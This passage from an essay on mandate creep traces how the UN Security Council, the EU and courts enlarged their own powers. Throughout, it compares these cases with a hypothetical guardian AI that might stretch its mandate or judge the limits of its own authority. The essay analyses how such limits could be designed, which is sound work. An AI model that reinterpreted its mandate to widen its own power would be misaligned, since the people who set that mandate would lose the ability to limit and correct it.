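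Diplomats use such phrases to keep a decision from becoming a precedent. The phrases may have reassured governments that worried about their own internal affairs, but they did little to restrain the Council. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a United Nations guide to the Council's practice, now includes internal conflicts with a regional dimension among its ordinary examples of a threat. I doubt that better wording would have helped. When a court disowns a precedent, the next case becomes harder to argue, but the Council can act without a precedent if it has nine votes and no veto.

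None of this was clearly mandate creep. The founders left the Council to decide what counts as a threat, so a broad reading may only use the discretion they granted. That describes the Rhodesian and South African findings fairly well. Somalia is closer to mandate creep, because the Council found a threat to *international* peace in suffering within one country.

### Courts and an epidemic

In 1993 and 1994 the Council created criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, through resolutions 827 and 955. Civil war was by then a familiar kind of threat, but courts were a new remedy. Article 41 does not mention courts, but its wording is that measures "may include" interrupting trade, communications and diplomatic relations. The UN guide classes the tribunals as Article 41 measures. The Council has also used its Chapter VII powers to send weapons inspectors to Iraq. Both tribunal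 resolutions refer to the "particular circumstances" of the country concerned.

China's representative objected that a tribunal's statute should be a treaty that states negotiate and ratify. China still voted for the Yugoslav tribunal, but later abstained on the Rwandan one. In the *Tadić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal's own judges upheld the Council's power to create it. In 2007 the Council went further and brought into force an agreement for a Lebanese tribunal that Lebanon's parliament had not ratified.

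The Council moved into public health in resolution 2177 (2014), when it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. "Unprecedented" suggests an exception, though less strongly than "unique". The Council also asked for much less than it had in Somalia or Haiti. It did not invoke Chapter VII, and mainly urged governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. The International Court of Justice had confined the World Health Organization to health matters in 1996, but no court has ruled that disease is outside the Security Council's job.

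The meaning has not widened steadily. *Taking Stock* (Musmeci, 2023) reports that in 2020 the Council described the coronavirus pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement. Yet Covid-19 killed far more people than Ebola, which the Council had called a threat to peace. Whether the Council calls something a threat seems to depend at least as much on what its members can agree on as on the size of the danger.

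### Making law for every state

Before September 2001 the Council had dealt with particular situations. Seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which treated international terrorism in general as a threat to the peace. It ordered every state, with no end date, to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze the funds of people involved in terrorism. The Council did not define terrorism, so each government could apply its own definition.

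Musmeci points out that only four states had joined the existing treaty on terrorist financing. Resolution 1373 imposed parts of it on all other states, and in places went beyond it. Hinojosa Martínez gives the example of frozen assets. The treaty covered money that someone had used or set aside for terrorist crimes, while the resolution also covered the funds of "associated persons and entities". The United States drafted the text, and the Council held no open debate before the vote. Musmeci thinks this, along with the mood after the attacks, explains why hardly any government protested.

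Resolution 1540 (2004) met more resistance. It required all states to pass laws barring non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. India complained that the Council was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation". Indonesia and Iran said that the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a global legislature, and Pakistan thought the threat was not imminent. Others accepted the resolution as a one-off. Switzerland called such lawmaking acceptable only "in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need".

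Algeria, a Council member, said that the Charter did not give the Council a mandate to legislate, but that the Council was acting in an exceptional manner. It then voted for the resolution, as did every other member. This is a very open case of mandate creep, since a member denied that the Council had the power and still helped it to use that power. The exception was stated only in speeches, and the duties the resolution imposed, like those in resolution 1373, had no time limit.

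Resolution 1540 overlaps with one of a guardian AI's central duties, stopping large-scale bioterrorism. The guardian could do this by breaking up particular plots or by requiring every country to rewrite its laws on laboratories. Both could fairly be called prevention, but the second would give the guardian far more power over how communities govern themselves.

Between 2014 and 2019 the Council passed four more resolutions of this kind, all aimed at foreign terrorist fighters, people who travel abroad to commit terrorist acts or train for them. Resolution 2178 (2014) required states to make such travel a crime. No treaty had dealt with these fighters, so the Council was now writing new law instead of spreading existing rules. Governments largely welcomed it. Musmeci believes that Chapter VII was meant for specific situations, but argues that this welcome now counts as later practice and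 so bears on the meaning of Article 41. By the test of order set out earlier, the mandate crept in 2001, because its principals accepted the change afterwards. Their acceptance may not extend to lawmaking on other subjects. Musmeci reads the 2004 debate as a sign that states are less willing to accept it outside terrorism.

### The legal arguments

Defenders of the Council's lawmaking point out that Article 41's list of measures is not exhaustive and that nothing in the Charter restricts the Council to threats from a named country. They add that negotiating a treaty can take years. Few people, they argue, would object if the Council ordered one country to fix dangerously weak terrorism laws, so it may give every country the same order if the danger is global.

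That last step resembles the aggregation argument in *Wickard v. Filburn*. Once the Council addresses all states together, nobody has to show that Uruguay's banking laws, for example, endanger anyone. Article 39 was supposed to require such a finding before the Council could give orders, and a finding about terrorism in general is much easier to make.

Opponents reply that the Council was set up, as Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote in 1971, "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". The Charter gives the task of encouraging the development of international law to the General Assembly, and it would be odd if the Council's fifteen members could impose rules that the Assembly, with nearly two hundred, can only recommend. Opponents add that new treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, and that no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions.

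Hinojosa Martínez takes the middle position that the Council can legislate, but within important legal, political and practical limits. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011), by contrast, argues that no legal means can stop the growth of the UN's powers, because there are no enforceable criteria and no compulsory procedure for settling disputes about them. It proposes relying instead on subsidiarity, the rule that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. The Council would then have to ask whether states could do the job themselves. This is a better test than whether something is a threat, but the Council would still decide whether it was met.

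The pessimism about the UN's own law seems right. The limits that worked came mostly from politics and from courts in other legal systems.

### What slowed the Council down

The veto is the clearest limit on this widening. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made the security risks of climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. More than 110 countries co-sponsored the draft and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate talks, where all countries take part. Supporters thought the draft was modest, since it would not have ordered anybody to cut emissions. But it was reasonable to worry that it would lead to broader measures, because the Council had gone from a "unique" response in Somalia to permanent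 laws for every state in under ten years.

The veto also protects expansions that have already happened. Under resolution 748, the sanctions on Libya were to last "until the Security Council decides" that Libya had complied, so any permanent member could keep them in place. In 2003 France threatened to do this until Libya offered more money to the families of people killed on a French airliner. Repealing resolution 1373 would likewise require all five permanent members to agree or abstain. Similarly, if only a consensus of major powers could change a guardian AI's mandate, it would be hard to enlarge the mandate formally, but equally hard to reverse an enlargement that came about in practice.

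States can also refuse to comply. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban on Libya unless the United States and Britain agreed to try the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. By the end of August both had accepted a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. The African decision was probably not their only reason, but sanctions have little effect if neighbours ignore them. Libya handed the two men over in 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The Council depends on states just as much when it uses force. According to the UN guide, states never concluded the agreements that would have given it troops, so it has to authorize whoever is willing to fight. A night watchman AI that could destroy an army's weapons by itself would not need anyone's cooperation.

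Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, brought the most successful legal challenge. From 1999 the Council built a blacklist of people it linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and every state had to freeze their assets. A Council committee added Kadi in 2001, without a trial or hearing. He sued in the European Union, which had frozen his funds to carry out the Council's order. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself or obtain proper judicial review. The court said it was reviewing a European regulation, not the Council's resolution, but the practical effect was much the same, because European governments could no longer be sure of obeying both the Council and their own courts.

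The Council responded in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to come off the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only inform the committee, where one objection was enough to keep a name on. Since a 2011 reform, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012 after such a review. The 2011 rule seems to me the most useful device in the Council's history for anyone designing a limited enforcer, because it makes continuing a measure harder than ending it. But it covers only one sanctions list, and neither the Ombudsperson nor the European judges ever narrowed what counts as a threat to the peace.

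### Gaza and the Board of Peace

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2803, which endorsed President Donald Trump's peace plan for Gaza, with thirteen votes in favour and Russia and China abstaining. The Council welcomed a new Board of Peace as a transitional administration that would set the framework and coordinate funding for rebuilding Gaza. It also authorized an international stabilization force. The Board and the force are authorized until the end of 2027, a time limit that resolutions 1373 and 1540 lacked.

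In January 2026, Trump and leaders of other states signed the Board's charter in Davos. The charter does not mention Gaza. It makes Trump chairman and gives the Board the general purpose of securing peace in places "affected or threatened by conflict". France declined to join, objecting among other things that the charter went beyond Gaza.

The Board's charter sets wider aims than the remit that the Council endorsed. The Council did not enlarge that remit, but the states that signed the charter were free to found an organisation with broader aims. The Board thus has one job from the Council and a broader one from those states, which are a different group of principals. The Council's authority and the 2027 deadline apply only to the job in Gaza, though the Board may well benefit elsewhere from the standing that the Council's endorsement gave it.

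### Threats that the Council left alone

The Council can call almost anything a threat, and the same discretion lets it ignore an obvious one. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, the kind of war the Charter's drafters had in mind. Some lawyers argue that the Council has a duty to act, because under Article 39 it "shall determine" the existence of a threat, but nobody could enforce such a duty.

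Some of the Council's failures did not involve a veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there to about 270 people. In November it set up a tribunal to try the killers.

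## How did the European Union come to legislate beyond its listed powers?

The European Union's treaties set out its powers in far more detail than the US Constitution or the UN Charter. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sorts policy fields into those where only the Union may legislate, those it shares with the member states, and those where it may only support what the states do. Public health and education are largely in the last group, where the Union may not harmonise national laws, meaning replace them with common rules. The Union has nevertheless banned tobacco advertising in newspapers. It has also capped the price of mobile calls made abroad and closed most of its market to seal products.

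The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes such laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, which is made up of national governments, then adopt them, usually by majority vote. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg can annul a law that exceeds the Union's powers, and an outvoted government can ask it to do so.

### Powers defined by a goal

The advertising ban, the price cap and the seal rules all rest on what is now Article 114 TFEU. It lets the Union harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, the area in which goods, people, services and capital move without internal frontiers. Lawyers call this a functional power because the treaty defines it by a goal instead of a subject. Unlike a power over fisheries, it covers any subject that affects the market. Article 114 excludes only taxes, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees,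 as the Oxford lawyer Stephen Weatherill points out in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011).

Lawmakers must also decide what a common rule will say. Suppose France allows a food additive and Denmark bans it, so French bakers can't sell biscuits containing it in Denmark. The Union can remove the obstacle by allowing the additive everywhere or by banning it everywhere, and either choice is a decision about health. Article 114 requires lawmakers to aim for a high level of health protection. A power over trade barriers therefore becomes a power over whatever the barriers are about, even if everyone acts in good faith.

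Article 352 is wider still. It lets the Union act when this is necessary to attain any of the treaties' objectives and the treaties "have not provided the necessary powers". But every government in the Council of Ministers must agree. The Lisbon Treaty, in effect since 2009, also bars the Union from using the article to harmonise laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation. Germany's constitutional court also requires both houses of the German parliament to approve each use in advance. *Competence Creep Revisited* (Garben, 2017) counts only about fourteen acts under Article 352 since Lisbon, none very conspicuous.

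So the vaguer power has lately been used less, mainly because one government can block it. But a veto only stops expansions that at least one government opposes. Harmonising laws for the market also needed unanimity until 1987, and Weatherill notes that legally doubtful laws went unchallenged in those years because every government had agreed to them.

### Parasols and ashtrays

In 1998 the Union adopted a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Member states must put a directive into effect through their own legislation. Germany, which had been outvoted, sued. It argued that the directive was really a health measure. It also argued that a near-total ban could hardly promote trade in advertising, since the only advertising still allowed, at the point of sale, made up just 2 per cent of the industry's spending on it.

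The Court of Justice (2000) agreed that the Union had exceeded its market power, and for the first time annulled a harmonising law on that ground. It held that such a law must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, and that differences between national rules and an "abstract risk" that they might hinder trade are not enough to justify one. Obstacles to trade that a law aims to prevent must be likely, and distortions of competition that it aims to remove must be appreciable. The judges reasoned that without that last condition the Union's powers would be "practically unlimited", because national laws often differ and the differences nearly always affect somebody's costs.

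Parts of the ban passed this test. Several countries were tightening their rules on advertising, so some would probably one day obstruct foreign newspapers and magazines carrying tobacco advertisements. Sports events were already moving to countries that allowed tobacco sponsorship. But a ban on advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays, or in cinemas, did nothing to help trade in them. The directive also let states keep stricter rules and did not guarantee that products complying with it could cross borders. Advertising agencies in permissive countries had an advantage, but the Court called its effects on competition "remote and indirect". The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar chain of economic effects in *Lopez* five years earlier.

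The treaty's express ban on harmonising health law limited what the Union could do under the health article, but the Union could still regulate health through its power to legislate for the internal market. The Court held that lawmakers may not use other articles to "circumvent" the ban, but that a law which meets the conditions of the market power is valid even if health was a "decisive factor" in its design.

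The Court annulled the whole directive because annulling only part of it would have meant rewriting it, which was the legislature's job. In its reasoning, the Court also described the narrower ban it would have accepted.

### Laws written to pass the test

In 2003 the legislature acted on the Court's hint and passed a new directive that covered the press, radio, online services and sponsorship, but not parasols and ashtrays. Germany sued again and lost. The Court of Justice's *The Court dismisses the action brought by Germany* (2006) explains that "printed publications" meant newspapers, periodicals and magazines, not posters or the bulletins of local associations. The ban did cover local newspapers that no foreigner would buy. Much as in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court did not require a link to cross-border trade in every case. It thought that exempting local papers would make the ban's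 limits uncertain.

The second ban was clearly narrower than the first, which could count as a success for judicial limits. Weatherill is much more sceptical, arguing that the 2000 judgment became a "drafting guide" for lawmakers. The Court's test depends on words such as "genuinely", "likely" and "appreciable". Union laws open with recitals, which are numbered statements of the reasons for the law, and lawmakers now use them to state that national rules differ and that obstacles are likely. When somebody challenges the law, the Court reads the recitals, hears the institutions that adopted it, and finds that the conditions are met.

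The cap on roaming charges, which the Court upheld in 2010, shows how little checking this can involve. The Union argued that member states would probably impose their own price caps, and that these would differ. Critics replied that countries had little reason to do so, because a national cap would have hurt a country's own phone companies for the benefit of foreign customers. The Court did not address this point. It relied on the recitals, the Commission's preparatory documents and what the Commission told it at the hearing.

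A prediction of this kind is nearly impossible to refute, because once the Union has adopted a common rule, nobody can observe what the states would have done without one. Anyone reviewing a guardian AI that had stopped a war it thought likely would face the same difficulty.

The test may also encourage broader laws. In 2004 the Court upheld a ban on snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, that applied everywhere in the Union except Sweden. On its own, the ban looks like the one on ashtrays, since it frees no trade. Weatherill can reconcile the two judgments only by treating the snus ban as part of a wider scheme for tobacco products. But that reading lets lawmakers save a doubtful ban by putting it inside a larger law, which Justice O'Connor complained about in *Raich*. The seal rules follow this pattern. They allow products from traditional Inuit hunts, so the Union could present a ban on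 nearly all others as helping the permitted ones to circulate.

In 2006 the Court annulled a decision on giving American authorities data about air passengers, because its recitals showed that it concerned public security and criminal law. The decision was one of the few measures to fail after 2000. Weatherill mostly blames the treaty, whose idea of an internal market is so broad that judges have few firm limits to apply. That seems right for laws like these, though it doesn't excuse the Court for ignoring good arguments about roaming.

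### Creep without legislation

Other critics put more of the blame on the judges. Vėlyvytė (2023), in *Competence creep in EU free movement case law*, argues that the Court's reading of the treaties is a major cause of creep, and often the dominant one. She examined cases under the free movement rules, which forbid member states to restrict trade and movement between them without good reason. The cases concerned healthcare, education, collective labour law and gambling, where the Union has passed hardly any harmonising laws except to write down what the Court had already decided. In the first three fields, she found patterns in the Court's reasoning that extend Union law into matters the treaties mostly leave to the states.

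The *Bosman* case on football transfers is an example of this reasoning. Governments argued that sport was a national matter. The Court answered that the case concerned the free movement of workers, a fundamental freedom, and that limits on the Union's power to legislate about culture were irrelevant. Football had to change its whole transfer system, although no legislature had voted for this. The states lost some control over sport without the Union gaining a general power to regulate it.

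Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, has called it a myth that the Court let the Union creep into national fields, and cites judgments that show more restraint. Vėlyvytė has the stronger case in the fields she studied, because so little legislation there could have caused the change. Her argument doesn't apply well to tobacco or roaming, where the legislature acted first and the Court was at fault for allowing it.

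Garben's account is broader than either. She distinguishes six forms of competence creep:

- **Indirect legislation** uses a functional power, such as Article 114, to regulate a field that the treaties leave to the states.
- **Case law** sets aside national rules, as in *Bosman*.
- **Trade agreements** with other countries restrict how states may regulate at home.
- **Economic governance** coordinates national economic policies, and affects many other fields along the way.
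- **Soft law** consists of targets and recommendations that do not bind anyone but put pressure on states that fall behind.
- **Parallel integration** takes place outside the Union's institutions, through separate treaties or cooperation between governments.

Most of the treaty reforms have tried to limit indirect legislation. Garben, whose concern is democratic control, considers it the least worrying of the six forms because it at least has to go through the legislative process, with its checks. She also warns that limiting one form can encourage another. This happened on a small scale with the ashtrays. After the Court ruled out a binding ban, the Council of Ministers returned to the subject in a non-binding recommendation on smoking.

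### The yellow card

The Lisbon Treaty let national parliaments object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity because the states could do the job themselves. The Court had done little to enforce this limit. It reasons that only the Union can create common rules, so a law that creates them satisfies subsidiarity almost by definition. According to Weatherill, by 2011 the Court had never found that a harmonising law breached subsidiarity.

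The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* sets out how national parliaments can object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, and eight weeks to send a reasoned objection. If the objections add up to a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on justice and security, they trigger a "yellow card" and the Commission must review its proposal. It may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons. A stronger "orange card", which has never been used, requires a majority of the votes. It allows the European Parliament or the governments to stop the proposal if enough of them agree that it breaches subsidiarity.

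National parliaments have shown three yellow cards:

| Year | Proposal | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike | Denied any breach, but withdrew the proposal because it lacked political support |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | Kept the proposal |
| 2016 | Revised rules on workers posted to other countries | Kept the proposal |

Even the 2012 withdrawal of the anti-strike rules was not quite a victory for subsidiarity. Parliaments in twelve countries had objected, as Fox reported in *EU anti-strike rules sink as parliaments wield Lisbon powers*, but the Commission withdrew the rules because it expected them to lack the votes to pass. The prosecutor's office went ahead in 2017 with 20 participating states, and the posted workers law passed in 2018 despite objections from 14 chambers in 11 countries.

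The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) calls the procedure for national parliaments' objections too cumbersome and finds little evidence that objections lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly. The Parliament would extend the deadline for objections to twelve weeks. A conference of parliamentary committees preferred ten weeks, with a threshold of a quarter for all proposals. Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes the lower threshold and says it would require a treaty change.

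More time would help, but the procedure has deeper faults. The body that wrote the proposal also judges the complaint about it. Subsidiarity is the wrong complaint for most cases of creep, because it concerns whether the Union should use a power, not whether it has one. The default is also wrong. After a yellow card, the proposal goes ahead unless its author decides otherwise, which is the reverse of the Security Council's Ombudsperson rule.

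### A treaty that excludes "pay"

One way to limit powers defined by goals is to list the subjects they exclude. In social policy, Article 153 TFEU lets the Union set minimum standards for working conditions, but excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike. The Union nevertheless adopted a directive on "adequate minimum wages" in 2022.

The directive required countries with a legal minimum wage to follow certain procedures and criteria when setting it. All countries had to promote collective bargaining, and those where agreements between unions and employers covered less than 80 per cent of workers also had to draw up an action plan. The directive did not set a wage or require any country to have a legal minimum. Denmark has none, and collective agreements cover about 84 per cent of its workforce, according to *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of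 Social Constitutionalism* (2026). The directive therefore required little change there in practice, but Denmark did not want the Union supervising wages at all and asked the Court to annul the directive.

In January 2025 Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, whose role was to give the Court independent advice, recommended annulling the whole directive. He argued that its object was to regulate pay, as its title suggested, even though its rules were loose. He also rejected a different treaty article as a substitute legal basis because, according to a Court of Justice summary (2025), lawmakers would be using a broader provision to "take back" a power that the treaty had expressly excluded.

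The Court disagreed that November. According to the Court of Justice's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in the determination of pay. The judges reasoned that a ban on everything that affects pay would leave the Union little of its power over working conditions. They upheld the directive except for two provisions. One listed factors that countries had to consider when setting minimum wages, such as purchasing power and productivity, and the other said that automatic indexation must never lower the minimum wage.

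The Court had to draw a line, because working hours and holidays also affect what an hour of work is worth, but the line it drew is hard to follow. Hurst points out in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* (2026) that the listed factors were only meant to guide governments, which could decide how much weight to give each one. The Court still treated them as direct interference, yet it accepted a duty to have procedures and criteria for setting wages. Hurst also warns that substantive rules can be written as procedural ones. This judgment may also become a drafting guide, since lawmakers can now see from it which form to choose.

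The exclusion did limit the Union. Nobody in the case claimed that it could set the level of wages, and two provisions that came close to doing so are gone. An exclusion in a guardian AI's mandate would probably shrink in the same way. If a clause forbidding the AI to interfere with religion covered every measure that affects a religious community, a sect could protect a weapons laboratory by building it under a temple. Somebody would have to add the word "directly" to the clause and then decide what it meant.

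### Enforcing the founding values

Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values, including equality, democracy and the rule of law. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22), which the Court decided in April 2026, the Commission challenged a 2021 Hungarian law that restricts what minors may see about homosexuality and changes of gender. The Commission relied partly on ordinary Union law, such as the rules on broadcasting and services, but it also argued that Hungary had breached Article 2 itself.

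Opponents of that argument say Article 2 gives the Union no field in which to act. Equality and human dignity are relevant to schools, families and almost everything else governments deal with, so a court that enforced them directly could review national laws in fields the states had kept. The treaties also have a separate procedure for serious breaches of the values, in which the other governments decide. Supporters answer that every member state accepted these values when it joined, and that holding a state to its promise gives the Union no new power to legislate. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who backed the Commission in June 2025, proposed a test that a state would fail only by negating a value, not by disagreeing about what the value requires.

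Both sides have a point. Judging national laws is an exercise of power even if it produces no legislation, but a finding under Article 2 adds fairly little to the Court's reach when a state has also broken ordinary Union law. A case that rested on Article 2 alone would be harder.

### The governments voted for it

Defenders of the Union reply to much of this that the member states are its principals, and that their governments voted for most of the laws in question. Social Europe's *EU Minimum Wage Directive Before the European Court of Justice* reports that 24 of the 27 states backed the minimum wage directive and only Denmark and Sweden voted against it. It seems odd to accuse the Union, as the states' agent, of escaping their control when they approved what it did.

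The reply answers the charge that officials in Brussels took power for themselves better than it answers the charge of creep. Ministers can pass a law by majority vote, but amending the treaties normally requires every member state to agree and ratify. Denmark agreed to a treaty that excluded pay. If 24 other governments could change that by voting for a directive, the exclusion would not protect a country that was outvoted.

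A better version of the reply relies on the treaties. When the states negotiated the Lisbon Treaty, they knew how the Court had interpreted the Union's power to legislate for the internal market, and worries about the Union's growing powers were part of the reason for reform. They still kept the power broad and relied on national parliaments as a check. That looks like acceptance by the parties entitled to give it, at least for the kinds of law the Court had already upheld. As with the Security Council's rules on terrorism, the acceptance came after the powers had grown.

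Governments also have their own reasons to let the Union's powers grow. Garben attributes part of the creep to "two-level games", in which national leaders bargain both abroad and at home. A minister who can't get a measure through the national parliament may find it easier to agree on it with other ministers in Brussels. The voters and parliaments that ratified the treaties are also principals, but they take no part in those negotiations. The European Parliament is quicker to object when it is excluded itself. In 2025 it objected to the Commission's plan to base an €800 billion defence programme on Article 122, an emergency power under which the Parliament has no vote.

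## What happens when a body decides the limits of its own powers?

Most of the limits described so far depended on a court. But courts also have limited powers, and they usually rule on those limits themselves. Lawyers use the German term *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for a body's power to decide the limits of its own powers. Neyman's shortcut, in which the ASI would work out the limits of its own mandate, would give the night watchman this power.

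### Why courts need some of it

If a court had to drop any case in which one side denied its jurisdiction, every defendant who expected to lose would deny it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, addresses this in Article 36(6), which provides that if there is a dispute about jurisdiction, "the matter shall be settled by the decision of the Court".

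Inside one country, a higher court can usually correct a lower one that claims too much power. The ICJ has no court above it, so its mistakes about its own jurisdiction stand. In the 1980s, Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting armed rebels. When the ICJ found that it had jurisdiction, the United States objected, stopped taking part and reserved its rights. *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* reprints the court's 1986 answer that this had no effect, because its decisions on jurisdiction are final and binding. The United States still didn't comply with the judgment.

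A court can be the final judge of its own powers and still be fairly harmless, because it needs others to carry out its decisions. A guardian AI that had the final say over its own powers could enforce its decisions itself.

### A tribunal rules on its own creation

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, was the first defendant before the Yugoslav tribunal, which the UN Security Council set up in 1993. His lawyers argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, and that states should have created one by treaty or by amending the UN Charter. The trial judges refused to consider the argument. They reasoned that the tribunal had a precise and narrow job, prosecuting serious violations of humanitarian law in one region, and that nothing suggested the Council wanted it to question the law that had set it up.

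The appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) took the opposite view in the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They distinguished a court's primary jurisdiction, which its founding text describes, from the incidental jurisdiction that comes with being a court. The incidental part includes *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide one's own jurisdiction. The tribunal would have had no power over anyone if the UN Security Council had created it unlawfully, so it had to review the Council's resolution to check its own jurisdiction. The judges accepted that founders may be able to limit this power, but only expressly, and the tribunal's statute was silent. One of the five, Judge Li, dissented on this point.

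The Council had created a "tribunal", and the judges inferred from that word a power to examine the Council's own acts, which is a strong use of implied powers. A guardian AI could reason the same way if the drafters of its mandate told it to "enforce" a rule without saying who decides what the rule covers.

After claiming the power, the judges used it with restraint. They held that the Council is not "unbound by law", and that even its finding of a threat to the peace must respect the purposes and principles of the UN. But they found that the fighting in Yugoslavia was a threat on any reading. Article 41's open-ended list of measures rules out only armed force, so the judges decided, this time unanimously, that the Council could create the tribunal.

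The judges' reading of Article 41 is a natural one, even though they had an interest in finding their own court lawful. A contrary ruling would also have undermined itself, since an unlawful tribunal has no authority to declare itself unlawful. The tribunal enlarged its authority by claiming that it could review the Council at all, and the Council had little reason to fight that claim after the ruling upheld its creation of the tribunal.

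### Letting the state decide

A self-judging clause lets the party that a rule is supposed to bind decide whether the rule applies. The best-known example is the Connally reservation, named after Senator Tom Connally of Texas, which limited the United States' consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. A state may consent in advance by a declaration, which applies to disputes with any other state that has made one, and it may exclude some subjects. When the United States made its declaration in 1946, the Senate excluded matters within the country's domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". France adopted nearly the same formula in 1949.

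In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), France lost at the ICJ because of its own self-judging clause, which let France decide which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the court's jurisdiction. Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two of its state banks had borrowed money abroad, partly from French investors, on bonds that France said promised repayment in gold. Norway later stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold and insisted on repaying the bonds in notes. France sued after thirty years of letters. Norway's own declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction contained no self-judging clause, but both countries had accepted jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity, so Norway invoked France's clause and called the loans a domestic matter. The judges decided by twelve votes to three that they had no jurisdiction. They declined to consider whether such a clause was compatible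 with Article 36(6), because neither side had challenged it.

Lauterpacht, one of the twelve, thought the majority had avoided the real problem. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957), he argued that the clause was invalid for two reasons. First, it took away the ICJ's power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, so the court could only register the defendant's decision. Second, a state that alone decides whether it has an obligation has "undertaken no obligation". Because France had treated the clause as essential, he thought its whole declaration was invalid too, and so he also found that the court had no jurisdiction.

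Norway had suggested a milder reading that would let the ICJ ignore the clause if a government invoked it in obvious bad faith. Lauterpacht had held a similar view in 1953 but now gave it up. A duty of good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can check it, and the clause was meant to prevent that check. Bad faith would also be hard to show, because almost everything a government does happens on its own territory or under its own laws, so it can call nearly any dispute domestic without lying.

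This last argument also applies to an enforcer. "Domestic" and "threat" are both open-textured terms, so a government that judges for itself what is domestic can stretch the word to cover a pathogen laboratory and send the guardian's inspectors away, while a guardian that judges for itself what is a threat can stretch that word to cover the biology department next door. Either may sincerely believe its interpretation is correct.

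### War, steel and national security

Judges have read a security exception in trade law as only partly self-judging, meaning that the country invoking it decides some, but not all, of the questions about whether it applies. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed situations, including "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades no WTO panel, the body of three experts that first hears a dispute, had to decide who judges whether the exception applies.

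From January 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its border on the way to Kazakhstan, and Ukraine complained to the WTO. As the WTO's *Russia* (2019) records, Russia argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel had no jurisdiction to examine the matter any further. The panel disagreed. It held that whether there was a war or emergency was a question of fact for the panel, while Russia could largely decide for itself what was necessary in response. Relations between Russia and Ukraine plainly met the first condition, and Russia won. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* mentions that Georges Abi-Saab chaired the panel. He had also been an appeals judge in *Tadić*, where the court likewise claimed a power of review and then ruled for the party that might have resisted it.

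The United States had less success when it cited national security for the tariffs it put on imported steel and aluminium in 2018. Many of the affected countries were its allies. Inside Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs* reports that four panels ruled against the United States on the same day in December 2022, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The panels found no emergency in international relations. A spokesperson for the Office of the US Trade Representative replied that the country had held for over seventy years that the WTO cannot review issues of national security (USTR 2022), and the United States kept the tariffs.

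The United States also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because Washington had blocked the appointment of new members for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely. Eight months later another panel ruled that China's retaliation against the same tariffs broke WTO rules, and USTR (2023) said it was pleased that the panel had recognised the tariffs as security measures. This panel had not second-guessed the American security claim, so welcoming its ruling was not quite a contradiction, but it suggests that the American objection to WTO judges was selective.

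The Russian panel's way of dividing the question seems sensible. A government gets some freedom in how it responds to danger, but it cannot invent the danger. This division has been easy to apply only in cases the government would have won anyway.

### Two courts with the last word

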